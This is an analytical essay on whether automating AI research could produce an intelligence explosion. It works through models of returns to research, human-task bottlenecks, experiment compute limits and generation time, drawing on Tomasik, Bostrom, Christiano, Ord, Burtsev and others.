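The AI systems in these experiments mostly improved programs that people could already read and improve. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the essayist Brian Tomasik saw this as a problem for the idea that a new phase begins when AI can understand itself. He asked, "What's so special about the point where machines can understand and modify themselves?" He pointed out that people already understand the source code of present-day AI and study it to improve it.

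Human designers were also far more intelligent than the systems they worked on, an advantage that a human-level AI would lack when improving itself. Tomasik thinks it is usually easier to raise the intelligence of something much less capable than oneself than to raise that of an equal. If so, AI should improve fastest while its designers are well ahead of it, and more slowly once it has to improve itself. He compares AI to a company catching up with the market leader. The company knows what to aim for and can take the leader's products apart, but it has nothing left to copy once it catches up.

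Tomasik was writing around 2014, and his premise is only half true of today's systems, since people understand the code but not the weights. But a human-level AI wouldn't necessarily understand the weights any better than people do.

### Two equations

Tomasik puts the usual argument for an intelligence explosion into two equations, in which I is the intelligence of AI systems and t is time. While people design AI, its intelligence grows at a constant rate c, which represents human engineering ability:

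`dI/dt = c, so I = I₀ + ct`

Once AI systems design themselves, the rate is proportional to their own intelligence:

`dI/dt = kI, so I = I₀e^(kt)`

Here I₀ is the starting level. An exponential curve eventually overtakes any straight line, but Tomasik points out that this could take a very long time if the constants are unfavourable.

Suppose AI reaches human parity at I = 100, and people have been raising I by 10 a year. If k is 0.02, AI designers working alone would start at only 2 a year. They would need about 80 years to reach the human rate, and about 133 years to catch up with the level people would have reached without them. If k is 1, they would start at 100 a year, ten times the human rate.

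At human parity, AI researchers are as good as human ones, so k mostly depends on how much AI labour a company can afford to run. If there are as many AI researchers as human ones, working at the same speed, they should make progress at the same rate, 10 a year, which makes k equal to 0.1. A k of 0.02 describes an AI workforce that does a fifth as much research as the human staff, and a k of 1 describes one that does ten times as much.

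A company with only a small AI workforce would have no reason to dismiss its human researchers. If they keep working, the two rates add together:

`dI/dt = c + kI`

Progress in the slow case then starts at 12 a year instead of 2. The table gives the level of AI in that case, with k = 0.02.

| Years after parity | People alone | AI alone | People and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
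| 10 | 200 | 122 | 233 |
| 50 | 600 | 272 | 1,131 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 739 | 3,933 |

Since kI can't be negative, adding AI researchers to an unchanged human staff cannot slow progress in this model. In practice it could, if the AI researchers used chips that people needed for experiments, but the company could reverse that allocation.

Tomasik's point about difficulty still holds despite this reply, but it applies to human designers too. People trying to improve an AI at I = 100 would also be trying to improve their equal, with nothing more intelligent to copy. If that is harder than improving a weak system, c should fall as AI approaches parity. Progress might then slow regardless of who did the research. That is a reason to doubt an explosion, but not to think that AI researchers would be worse at the job than people.

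Tomasik also doubts that progress should be proportional to intelligence. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who observed that computers made engineers much more effective for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. The engineers became "smarter", in Hanson's sense, but their design problems became harder. Whether better AI researchers could outpace harder problems depends on the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

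### Copies, speed and shared learning

Despite his objection, Tomasik regards the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them as perhaps the strongest arguments for a rapid takeoff. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person could do the work of 10,000 engineers if its output rose in proportion. He expects the world to have far more human AI developers than that by the time such a system exists. But given sufficient hardware, its owners could run enough copies to do more thinking than all those developers combined.

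Human researchers need two decades or more of education, and a company has to find each one individually. Once a company has trained an AI that can do research, it can run another copy wherever it has a free computer, and the copies don't need to sleep. Tomasik guessed that AI research would go at least 10 times as fast with 10 to 50 times as much funding, though he gave no data.

Copies of an AI model can also gain a skill without each having to learn it separately. When a human researcher finds a better method, colleagues have to read about it and practise it. A laboratory could train the method into its model's weights, and every copy started afterwards would have the skill. The same process would spread mistakes. A hundred copies of one model may also be more likely than a hundred people to propose the same experiment.

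Economists allow for duplicated work by assuming that progress grows less than proportionally with research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises effort to a power λ between 0 and 1. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as much effort would produce only ten times as much progress.

Having more researchers may also not make up for lower ability. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, criticises growth models that add up all researchers on a single scale. Such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and the same claim about weak AI systems would be just as implausible. On this view, human parity matters because copying an AI system becomes much more useful once the system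 is a first-rate researcher.

Greater speed alone might raise the rate of progress only once. Tomasik cites Hanson's argument that faster minds would bring a one-time jump in economic output but not necessarily a higher rate of growth afterwards. If AI researchers think ten times as fast as people and stay at that speed, progress may become ten times as fast and then stay at that rate. Even this one-time gain could be hard to achieve. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that faster thinkers would soon have to wait for slower processes. For example, they would still have to wait three months for a three-month training run to finish.

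Progress keeps accelerating only if the research improves the researchers, and people who use their own products improve only slightly. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making web searches 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and their next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Staff who relied on Google's services for nearly everything would gain close to 10%.

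AI researchers would be much closer to that extreme, because the company could replace each of them with the product. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, and those researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computing power. The laboratory can now run 2,000. If human researchers had made the same discovery, the laboratory would have had AI that needed less computing power, but no more researchers. This increase in the number of researchers is probably the most important thing AI designers would add, and it doesn't require them to understand the system better than people do.

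Weaker AI systems can have these advantages too. A company can copy one just as easily as a human-level system, and often more cheaply. Tomasik expected there to be plenty of slightly sub-human AI systems by the time human-level AI arrived, and he thought they would help people keep up.

### Crossover

Bostrom discussed the change from human to AI designers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, he described progress with this equation:

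`rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance`

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving a system, weighted by their skill. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In these terms, Tomasik's objection is that recalcitrance may rise as AI approaches human level, while copying and speed would increase optimization power.

Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which a system contributes more to its own improvement than others do. He expected the feedback loop to take hold after that point, because any gain in the system's ability would make it better at the work responsible for most of its improvement.

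Crossover need not coincide with parity, because parity concerns how good an AI researcher is and crossover concerns how much of the work AI does. In the combined version of Tomasik's equations, people contribute c and AI contributes kI, so the two are equal when I = c/k. With c at 10 a year:

- if k is 0.02, crossover comes at I = 500, about 25 years after parity;
- if k is 0.1, it comes exactly at parity, I = 100;
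- if k is 1, it comes at I = 10, long before parity.

A single AI researcher as good as the best human specialist would add very little to a company with thousands of staff. A very large number of weaker systems might do most of the company's research before any one of them matched that specialist, provided they could do enough of the different tasks.

The equations also show that crossover itself is not a sudden event. When AI's contribution equals that of people, total progress is exactly twice what people would achieve alone. If k is large, the rate can rise very steeply after crossover, but it will already have been rising steeply beforehand.

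For a single AI project, "others" includes everyone whose work the project uses, such as chip makers, universities and competitors. *Superintelligence 6* compares two projects that both start at a tenth of the size of the rest of the world. One supplies everything it needs to improve itself, so it has already passed crossover. The other gets most of its improvement from outside and doesn't reach crossover until it is as large as the rest of the world. The guide's discussion adds that the rest of the world would be growing too, partly through other AI projects, so the size needed for crossover would keep rising. A project could become vastly more capable than humanity was in 2014 without reaching crossover. AI systems as a group might therefore do most of the world's AI research while each project still depended mainly on other projects.

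Bostrom also suggested that recalcitrance might be low around human level. A human-level AI that read very quickly might become much more capable by reading the whole internet, and its owners might buy much more hardware for it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks why such a fast reader wouldn't have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Tomasik makes the same objection, and the history of language models supports it. Companies trained them on enormous collections of text long before the models could do research, and much of the easy gain that Bostrom expected after human level came earlier.

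### The last human tasks

Tomasik quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that when one part of a system can improve itself, the other parts "start acting as bottlenecks". If AI does most of the research, the remaining human work may determine how fast the whole process goes.

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The project still takes 10 days, so it goes 10 times as fast. In general, if automated work takes no time:

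`speed-up = 1 / (1 − automation share)`

The automation share has to measure the human working time that AI replaces, because counting tasks would give a five-minute job the same weight as a month's work. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when part of it runs in parallel.

If a research project takes 100 days, automating the first half of the work makes it only twice as fast. Raising automation from 90% to 99% saves only nine more days, but it shortens the project from ten days to one. Automating the last human tasks can therefore speed up research far more than their share of the work suggests.

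Real AI systems take time to do their work. If they are s times as fast as people, the speed-up becomes:

`speed-up = 1 / ((1 − share) + share/s)`

| Automation share | Automated work takes no time | 20 times as fast as people | 1,000 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 16.8 | 91 |
| 100% | no limit | 20 | 1,000 |

Replacing people in the last 1% of the work matters more when AI does the rest faster. If AI is 20 times as fast as people, this step raises the overall speed-up from 16.8 to 20. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, it raises the speed-up from 91 to 1,000.

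These figures leave out time when people and AI are both waiting. Suppose 30 of the 100 days go on a training run that nobody can shorten. If AI takes over all the other work and does it 20 times as fast, the project takes 33.5 days, so it is only about three times as fast overall. Removing the last person would then have much less effect, because the training run would take up most of the remaining time.

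The simple formula also assumes that nothing can make up for a missing task. If people can choose only ten experiments a week, then it doesn't matter how many more the AI systems could run. But a laboratory might run a thousand experiments of middling promise instead of waiting for people to choose the ten best. This would use a lot of computing power, but it would make human judgement less important.

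### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's economic model allows for this kind of substitution. In his model, AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips can do a share α of research tasks, and a fixed number of people, L, do the rest. He calls α "capability" and the amount of research each chip can produce on the tasks AI can do "efficiency." If a system gets better at a task it could already do, he counts that as a gain in efficiency.

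However efficient AI becomes, the human tasks limit total research output to:

`L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))`

The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. If σ is 0, no substitution is possible, and the formula gives L/(1 − α), the same limit as in the simple calculation. Automating 90% of the tasks can then multiply output by at most 10. Tadepalli's main estimate for σ is 0.61, which raises that limit to about 370.

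Output can't reach the limit without enough AI labour. Suppose the chips can supply 20 times as much research labour as the human staff. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's formula puts total output at about 4.8 times the human level when AI can do half the tasks, about 20 times when it can do 90%, and 21 times when it can do all of them. Automating the last tenth of the tasks therefore adds little. If the chips can supply 1,000 times as much labour, output is about 200 times the human level with 90% of tasks automated and 1,001 times with all of them automated. As in the simpler calculation, the last tasks matter most when AI labour is extremely abundant.

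In the model, neither kind of progress is enough without the other. If AI becomes more efficient but learns new tasks too slowly, research is eventually held up by the tasks people still have to do. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers.

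He then asks whether both are growing fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human staff. Each must grow faster than the research effort that produced it, because further improvements become harder to find. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. That is just over the factor of 2 that continued acceleration requires. But published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, so this narrow margin could easily be wrong.

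The estimate for capability is much higher. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still did half the research, one doubling would reduce their share to about 20% and another to about 8%. On this estimate, doubling research effort raises the limit set by human tasks about 11-fold, far more than the model requires.

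METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, and the tasks may not represent how researchers spend their time. Short tasks can also be difficult. A senior researcher might need only an hour to decide which project to cancel, but the decision might depend on years of experience. If AI learned such tasks much later than we would expect from their length, human work would hold back progress more than Tadepalli estimates.

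To allow for errors in his inputs, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs, only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of the runs, which is a more robust result. This suggests that in the long term, the number of AI researchers a company can run may limit progress more than the tasks those researchers cannot do.

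The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It shows that acceleration could sustain itself while people still had work to do, but it can't show what would happen under full automation, because the human share keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

### Weaker systems come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave a general reason to expect gradual change. It is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something, so somebody usually makes that version first. By this reasoning, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that excels at it. People would already be using the mediocre systems to speed up research when the excellent ones arrived. The mediocre systems would also have found many of the easier improvements, leaving fewer for their successors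 to find quickly.

Experience so far fits this fairly well. AI systems below human parity have improved scaffolds and training code. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* says coding assistants are making AI research much easier, and it treats self-improvement as real but does not expect it to cause a fast takeoff.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the argument online, Yudkowsky accepted that slightly worse systems would come first, but denied that their effects would be only slightly smaller. He noted that perhaps an hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did, but it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He also pointed to the Go program AlphaGo, which used mostly existing techniques but broke the trend in playing strength.

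The nuclear example is less favourable to Yudkowsky than it seems. If each fission causes an average of m others, with m below 1, a pile multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by 1/(1 − m), which is 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. Someone could therefore see the critical point coming by measuring neutrons, but not by waiting for useful power. The same formula applies to automated research, with the automation share in place of m. In both cases the multiplier rises continuously, but most of the rise happens when m or the automation share is close to 1.

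Yudkowsky thought recursive self-improvement would still be a new kind of process, because people cannot copy and edit their own minds. In his example, an AI company uses one system on a dozen other projects, where it helps to build smaller AIs. The company then sets the next generation to work on improving itself. That system is much better at rebuilding AI, so the company gives it ten times as much computing power. The earlier system had nearly all the same technology, but nobody had used it in this way.

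AI could bring a sudden gain if a company had overlooked using it in its own research. That seems less likely now that companies deliberately build AI systems to do research. Yudkowsky sees human evolution as a sudden gain from a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain. Christiano argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their usefulness in technology, so their usefulness could jump when something else changed. AI developers, by contrast, try to make even the weaker versions useful. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows how much general ability a small design change can bring, and that developers might find such a change late. Christiano doesn't rule that out, and he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

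Christiano's argument also gives little indication of how steep a gradual change might be. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

Full automation would still bring a sharp change if the last human tasks were automated at the same time and everything else was already very fast. The last tasks might be automated together if they all depended on one missing ability, such as judging which line of research will succeed. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* divides the work of improving AI into categories, some of which weak systems can help with early while others need more intelligence. If AI becomes able to do the categories one at a time, the share of work that is automated rises in steps, and each step speeds up the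 search for the next. But if a single new model took the share from 90% to 100%, research would suddenly speed up about threefold if AI worked 20 times as fast as people, and about a hundredfold if it worked 1,000 times as fast.

A company could also suddenly speed up research by changing its rules. Suppose AI systems can do all the research, but a person has to approve each experiment, and approval accounts for one of every 100 days the work used to take. If the AI systems do the other 99 days of work 1,000 times as fast, almost all the remaining time is spent waiting for approval. Dropping the rule would immediately make research about 11 times as fast, without any improvement in the AI.

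## Would the improvement loop sustain itself once AI did all the research?

Automating the last human tasks could make research much faster, but progress would keep speeding up only if each improvement increased the research workforce's abilities by more than it increased the difficulty of finding the next improvement. The returns to research, r, measure this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

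### How long each doubling takes

Consider a company with a fixed number of chips, whose AI systems do all its research. Let A be the efficiency of its software, so that doubling A lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let C be all the research done so far. In suitable units, the definition of r gives:

`A = C^r`

The AI researchers add to C at a rate proportional to their number:

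`dC/dt = kA`

For A to double, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are there to do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of:

`2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)`

If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so every doubling takes equally long. The table shows the length of each doubling in months, assuming the first takes six.

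| Returns to research | First | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.4 | 6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| r = 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| r = 0.7 | 6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 87 |

With r at 1.4, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 33 months. With r at 0.7, efficiency still grows without limit, but the tenth doubling alone takes more than seven years. The AI researchers could start out equally able in both cases, so human parity doesn't determine which path a company follows.

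This model counts every improvement as extra copies of the same researcher. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) calls such growth a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also make their successors more intelligent.

### What past progress suggests about r

Companies have not yet automated all their research, so estimates of r come from the period when people did most of it. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency grows ninefold each year, which is two triplings, while effort triples, r is 2.

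Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this kind of comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected studies of how quickly AI software had become more efficient. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given level of performance halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The equivalent figure for language models was about 8 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). The cost of running a language model of a given quality had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of that drop.

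Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of both training and running AI doubles about every six months. They thought efficiency was probably growing faster than the number of researchers, which puts r above 1. They also thought their figures missed a good deal of progress, because much of the value of recent AI comes from new abilities rather than from doing old tasks more cheaply.

Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates of efficiency growth. They also cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year. The table combines each efficiency estimate with both ends of that range.

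| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Learning to predict text, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Learning to predict text, another estimate | 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
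| Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling | 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Most of these values are at or above 1, but they range from 0.4 to 3.3, and the loop behaves very differently below 1 than above it. The historical data therefore give some support for a self-sustaining loop but are far from establishing one.

The gap between small and frontier models also suggests that many improvements help only when companies use more computing power as well. If so, a company with a fixed number of chips might find that such improvements eventually stopped helping. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap, that researchers found methods suited to large scales because their companies kept buying more chips. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers might look for different methods and find them.

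### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues allow AI researchers to become better as well as more numerous. Their basic model of recursive self-improvement has two production functions, which are rules for how much output given inputs produce. In the first, human labour and AI capability produce improvements in algorithmic efficiency. In the second, algorithmic efficiency and training compute produce AI capability. This creates a loop in which more efficient algorithms lead to more capable AI, which improves the algorithms further.

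They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in efficiency increases the rate of new improvements by more than 1%:

`direct effect of efficiency + (effect of capability on improvements × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1`

The direct effect covers how past discoveries make later ones easier or harder. In established industries it is well below 1, so the rest has to come through AI capability. To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it:

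`returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1`

They set the returns to research at 1, assuming that efficiency and effort both triple each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability. The effect of capability on research effort then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a one-point gain on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made research 15% more productive.

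As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have raised productivity about ninefold.

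This calculation is very loose. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and the staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The gain per point could also have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, for example, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

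A loop can be too weak to sustain acceleration and still have a large effect. If each point brings 9% and the threshold is 15%, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. A 1% gain in efficiency then leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. As long as staff and chips kept growing steadily, progress would eventually be about 2.5 times as fast as without the loop. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports METR's finding that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. That speedup would fit a loop of this kind, though it could have other causes.

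The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have a strength of only 0.1 to 0.2 on the same scale, which would make progress at most about 25% faster. It would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam points to OpenAI's records of its own research, in which models completed only 86% of the shortest tasks without help, those that would take a person less than 15 minutes. From January to July 2026, the length of task that the models could complete 80% of the time stayed at about 15 minutes.

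Naam's evidence is good reason to doubt that AI is about to take over all research. It is weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards, because a loop that still needs people to intervene every few minutes could become much stronger once it no longer needed them. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he expects returns to keep diminishing.

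Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the missing number, which is more useful for the fully automated case. On older data, a gain of one index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more AI researchers. They assume that a company spends efficiently, so an input that takes half the research budget accounts for half the response. Each point would then raise research effort by 15 to 30% if AI researchers were the only input, which is at or above the threshold, but by about 7 to 15% if half the budget went on experiments, which is at or below it.

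### Would AI researchers run out of experiments?

On those figures, the answer depends heavily on how much computing power research needs for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing for experiments and other development work, and 10% for final training runs.

The basic model can include this limit. Suppose researchers and experiments contribute equally, so that doubling the researchers alone raises research output by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. With r at 1.4, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.64 times as much research as the last. The company does research only 1.41 times as fast, so the doublings take 6, 7.0 and 8.1 months instead of getting shorter. In general, the loop sustains itself if:

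`r × share of research that depends on AI labour > 1`

If the share is one half, r has to exceed 2, and if it is one third, r has to exceed 3. Only the most favourable estimate in the earlier table is that high.

Past growth can make the loop look stronger than it would be with a fixed supply of chips. While software was improving, the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, so companies were running more experiments as they added researchers. If the extra experiments caused much of the software progress, adding AI researchers alone would achieve less than the historical value of r suggests.

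Forethought replies that software improvements also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If an improvement halves it, the company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. The numbers of researchers and experiments then both double, and the loop sustains itself whenever r is above 1, as in the original model.

The strength of this reply depends on which experiments are useful. Testing an idea on a model of fixed ability takes less compute as software improves. But if ideas must be tested at nearly the scale of the next frontier model, and the company always uses all its chips for that model, each test will keep taking about the same share of the chips. The company could then have twice as many AI researchers competing for the same number of large experiments.

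Researchers have not settled how well extra labour can make up for a lack of experiments. One attempt to estimate this used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as inconclusive. They propose that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

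### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, so each later catch takes longer. Adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Using AI researchers wouldn't remove this problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

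The basic model already includes this effect. If each doubling of efficiency took no more research than the last, C would grow by equal steps instead of by a constant factor, and the loop would accelerate far more sharply than in any row of the table. The model's outcome depends only on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

One of Thorstad's examples shows how much difference this makes. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times in all. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold over the same period, and companies kept up the pace by increasing research effort about 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Dividing the 21 doublings of transistors by the four of effort gives an r of roughly 5. Chip research became much harder, but if the number of chip researchers had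 grown in proportion to the number of transistors, research effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty. Chip makers couldn't turn transistors into engineers, but a company with fully automated research could come much closer to doing that.

Software may have lower returns than chips did, but Thorstad's stronger point is about how long high returns would last. The kind of intelligence explosion he criticises requires rapid growth over several factors of ten. Chalmers had used the example of Turing to defend the link between intelligence and design ability, and Thorstad objects that a single success from the earliest days of computing is weak evidence about later stages. The same objection applies to estimates of r, because a value of 1.4 today doesn't show that r will still be above 1 after ten more doublings.

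Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways rapid progress could end early. First, some parts of a system have little room for improvement. If low-level code already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, for example, AI can only make it twice as fast. Second, AI may improve some parts much more than others, and the parts that lag behind would then hold back the whole system, much as the last tasks left to humans can hold back research. They call these short periods of rapid progress "growth spurts" and expect them to come mainly from work that AI can check easily.

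Even if r later fell below 1, the burst could still be very large. If r stayed at 1.4 for five doublings first, software would become 32 times as efficient in 21 months.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. Ord shows that this comparison depends on how performance is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains the same number of points every year multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor each year, which is exponential growth.

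This weakens Thorstad's argument about sublinear growth, but it also makes an intelligence explosion harder to define. Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by measuring how much research a new system gets done, since that determines whether the loop speeds up.

### How short can each cycle get?

In the basic model, an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, it often can't do so until a new AI model has been trained, which can take months. Ord calls the time each cycle of the loop takes the "generation time", and argues that it largely determines how explosive the growth can be.

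If every generation takes three months, a company can complete only four in a year. Each may be a much bigger improvement than the last, so growth can be faster than exponential, but capability can't reach infinity by any fixed date. That would require generations to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Halving the time for each generation would be enough, since 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years, but the sum of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on grows without limit.

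The size of each improvement hardly matters for this result. With finite improvements, the loop can pass every finite level within four years only if infinitely many generations fit into that time, and then even a small fixed improvement per generation is enough. Ord concludes that such a loop would by default grow faster than exponentially but without a vertical asymptote, a combination the usual equations rule out.

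The 33-month limit in the example with r at 1.4 therefore arises only because the example leaves out delays. Doubling times may really shorten for a while, but they can't keep shrinking to zero if each generation has a minimum length.

Forethought suggests that AI researchers could keep shortening their training runs by making them more efficient. However, a company that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Ord expects each kind of cycle to reach a minimum length eventually. Cycles that change only the scaffold are much shorter, but the fixed model limits how much they can improve the system.

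He considers one sequence plausible. Progress starts out exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Well after that, progress levels off as the systems approach some limit, which might be the limit of the chips, the data or neural networks in general.

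Ord also warns against reading too much into short-run data. If monthly growth rates rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in the same way, growth would look explosive but never reach a vertical asymptote. Whether growth reaches one depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, so measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out an asymptote without strong assumptions. They can still show whether progress is speeding up now.

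### A threshold that isn't a level of intelligence

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, brings delay and difficulty together in a model of the whole research process, including any people who take part. The outcome depends on a "recursive reproduction number", which resembles the number epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

`R = (share of the gain that gets through × gain in research productivity) / growth in difficulty`

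When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, just as a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. The improvement's effects fade if R is below 1.

Suppose a one-unit improvement in AI could make research 30% more productive, and the next unit is 20% harder to achieve. If only half of the potential gain gets through testing, review and training into the next system, R is 0.5 × 30/20, or 0.75. If the company improves its procedures so that 80% gets through, R rises to 1.2 and the loop becomes self-amplifying, even though the AI is no more intelligent than before.

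In the basic model, R equals r, the returns to research. Doubling efficiency doubles the rate of research, but it also makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^(1/r). Measured in doublings, the gain is 1 and the growth in difficulty is 1/r, and the ratio of the two is r. Cunningham and colleagues reached a closely related threshold by a different method.

Burtsev separates this threshold from the speed of progress. In his simplest model, hiring more people or buying more computing power can speed up progress without changing R, so a company can advance quickly even if its loop doesn't amplify itself. A company can also cross the threshold and see no obvious change for some time, because the amplification starts very slowly.

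Delay limits how fast the amplification can become. However much research a company does, a small lead can't grow faster than:

`maximum growth rate = ln(R) / delay`

With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead takes at least about ten months to double. Halving the delay halves that minimum. Adding researchers can't reduce it unless they also shorten the delay.

Harder problems can end the amplification. Burtsev illustrates this with several scenarios in which capability runs from 0 today to a limit of 1, and research gets harder as capability approaches the limit. He places artificial general intelligence, by which he means broad competence at a chosen set of tasks, at 0.5. In a scenario with fairly weak feedback, R rises slightly above 1 early on, but his formula puts it at only about 0.75 by the time AI reaches that level. Even so, AI gets there in about 13 years instead of the 24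 it would take without any feedback.

Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not as forecasts. The loop fades because he assumes a fixed limit, and he notes that a new architecture or scientific idea could raise that limit and start another period of amplification. The scenarios still show that a loop can amplify itself before AI reaches a human-like level and stop doing so afterwards.

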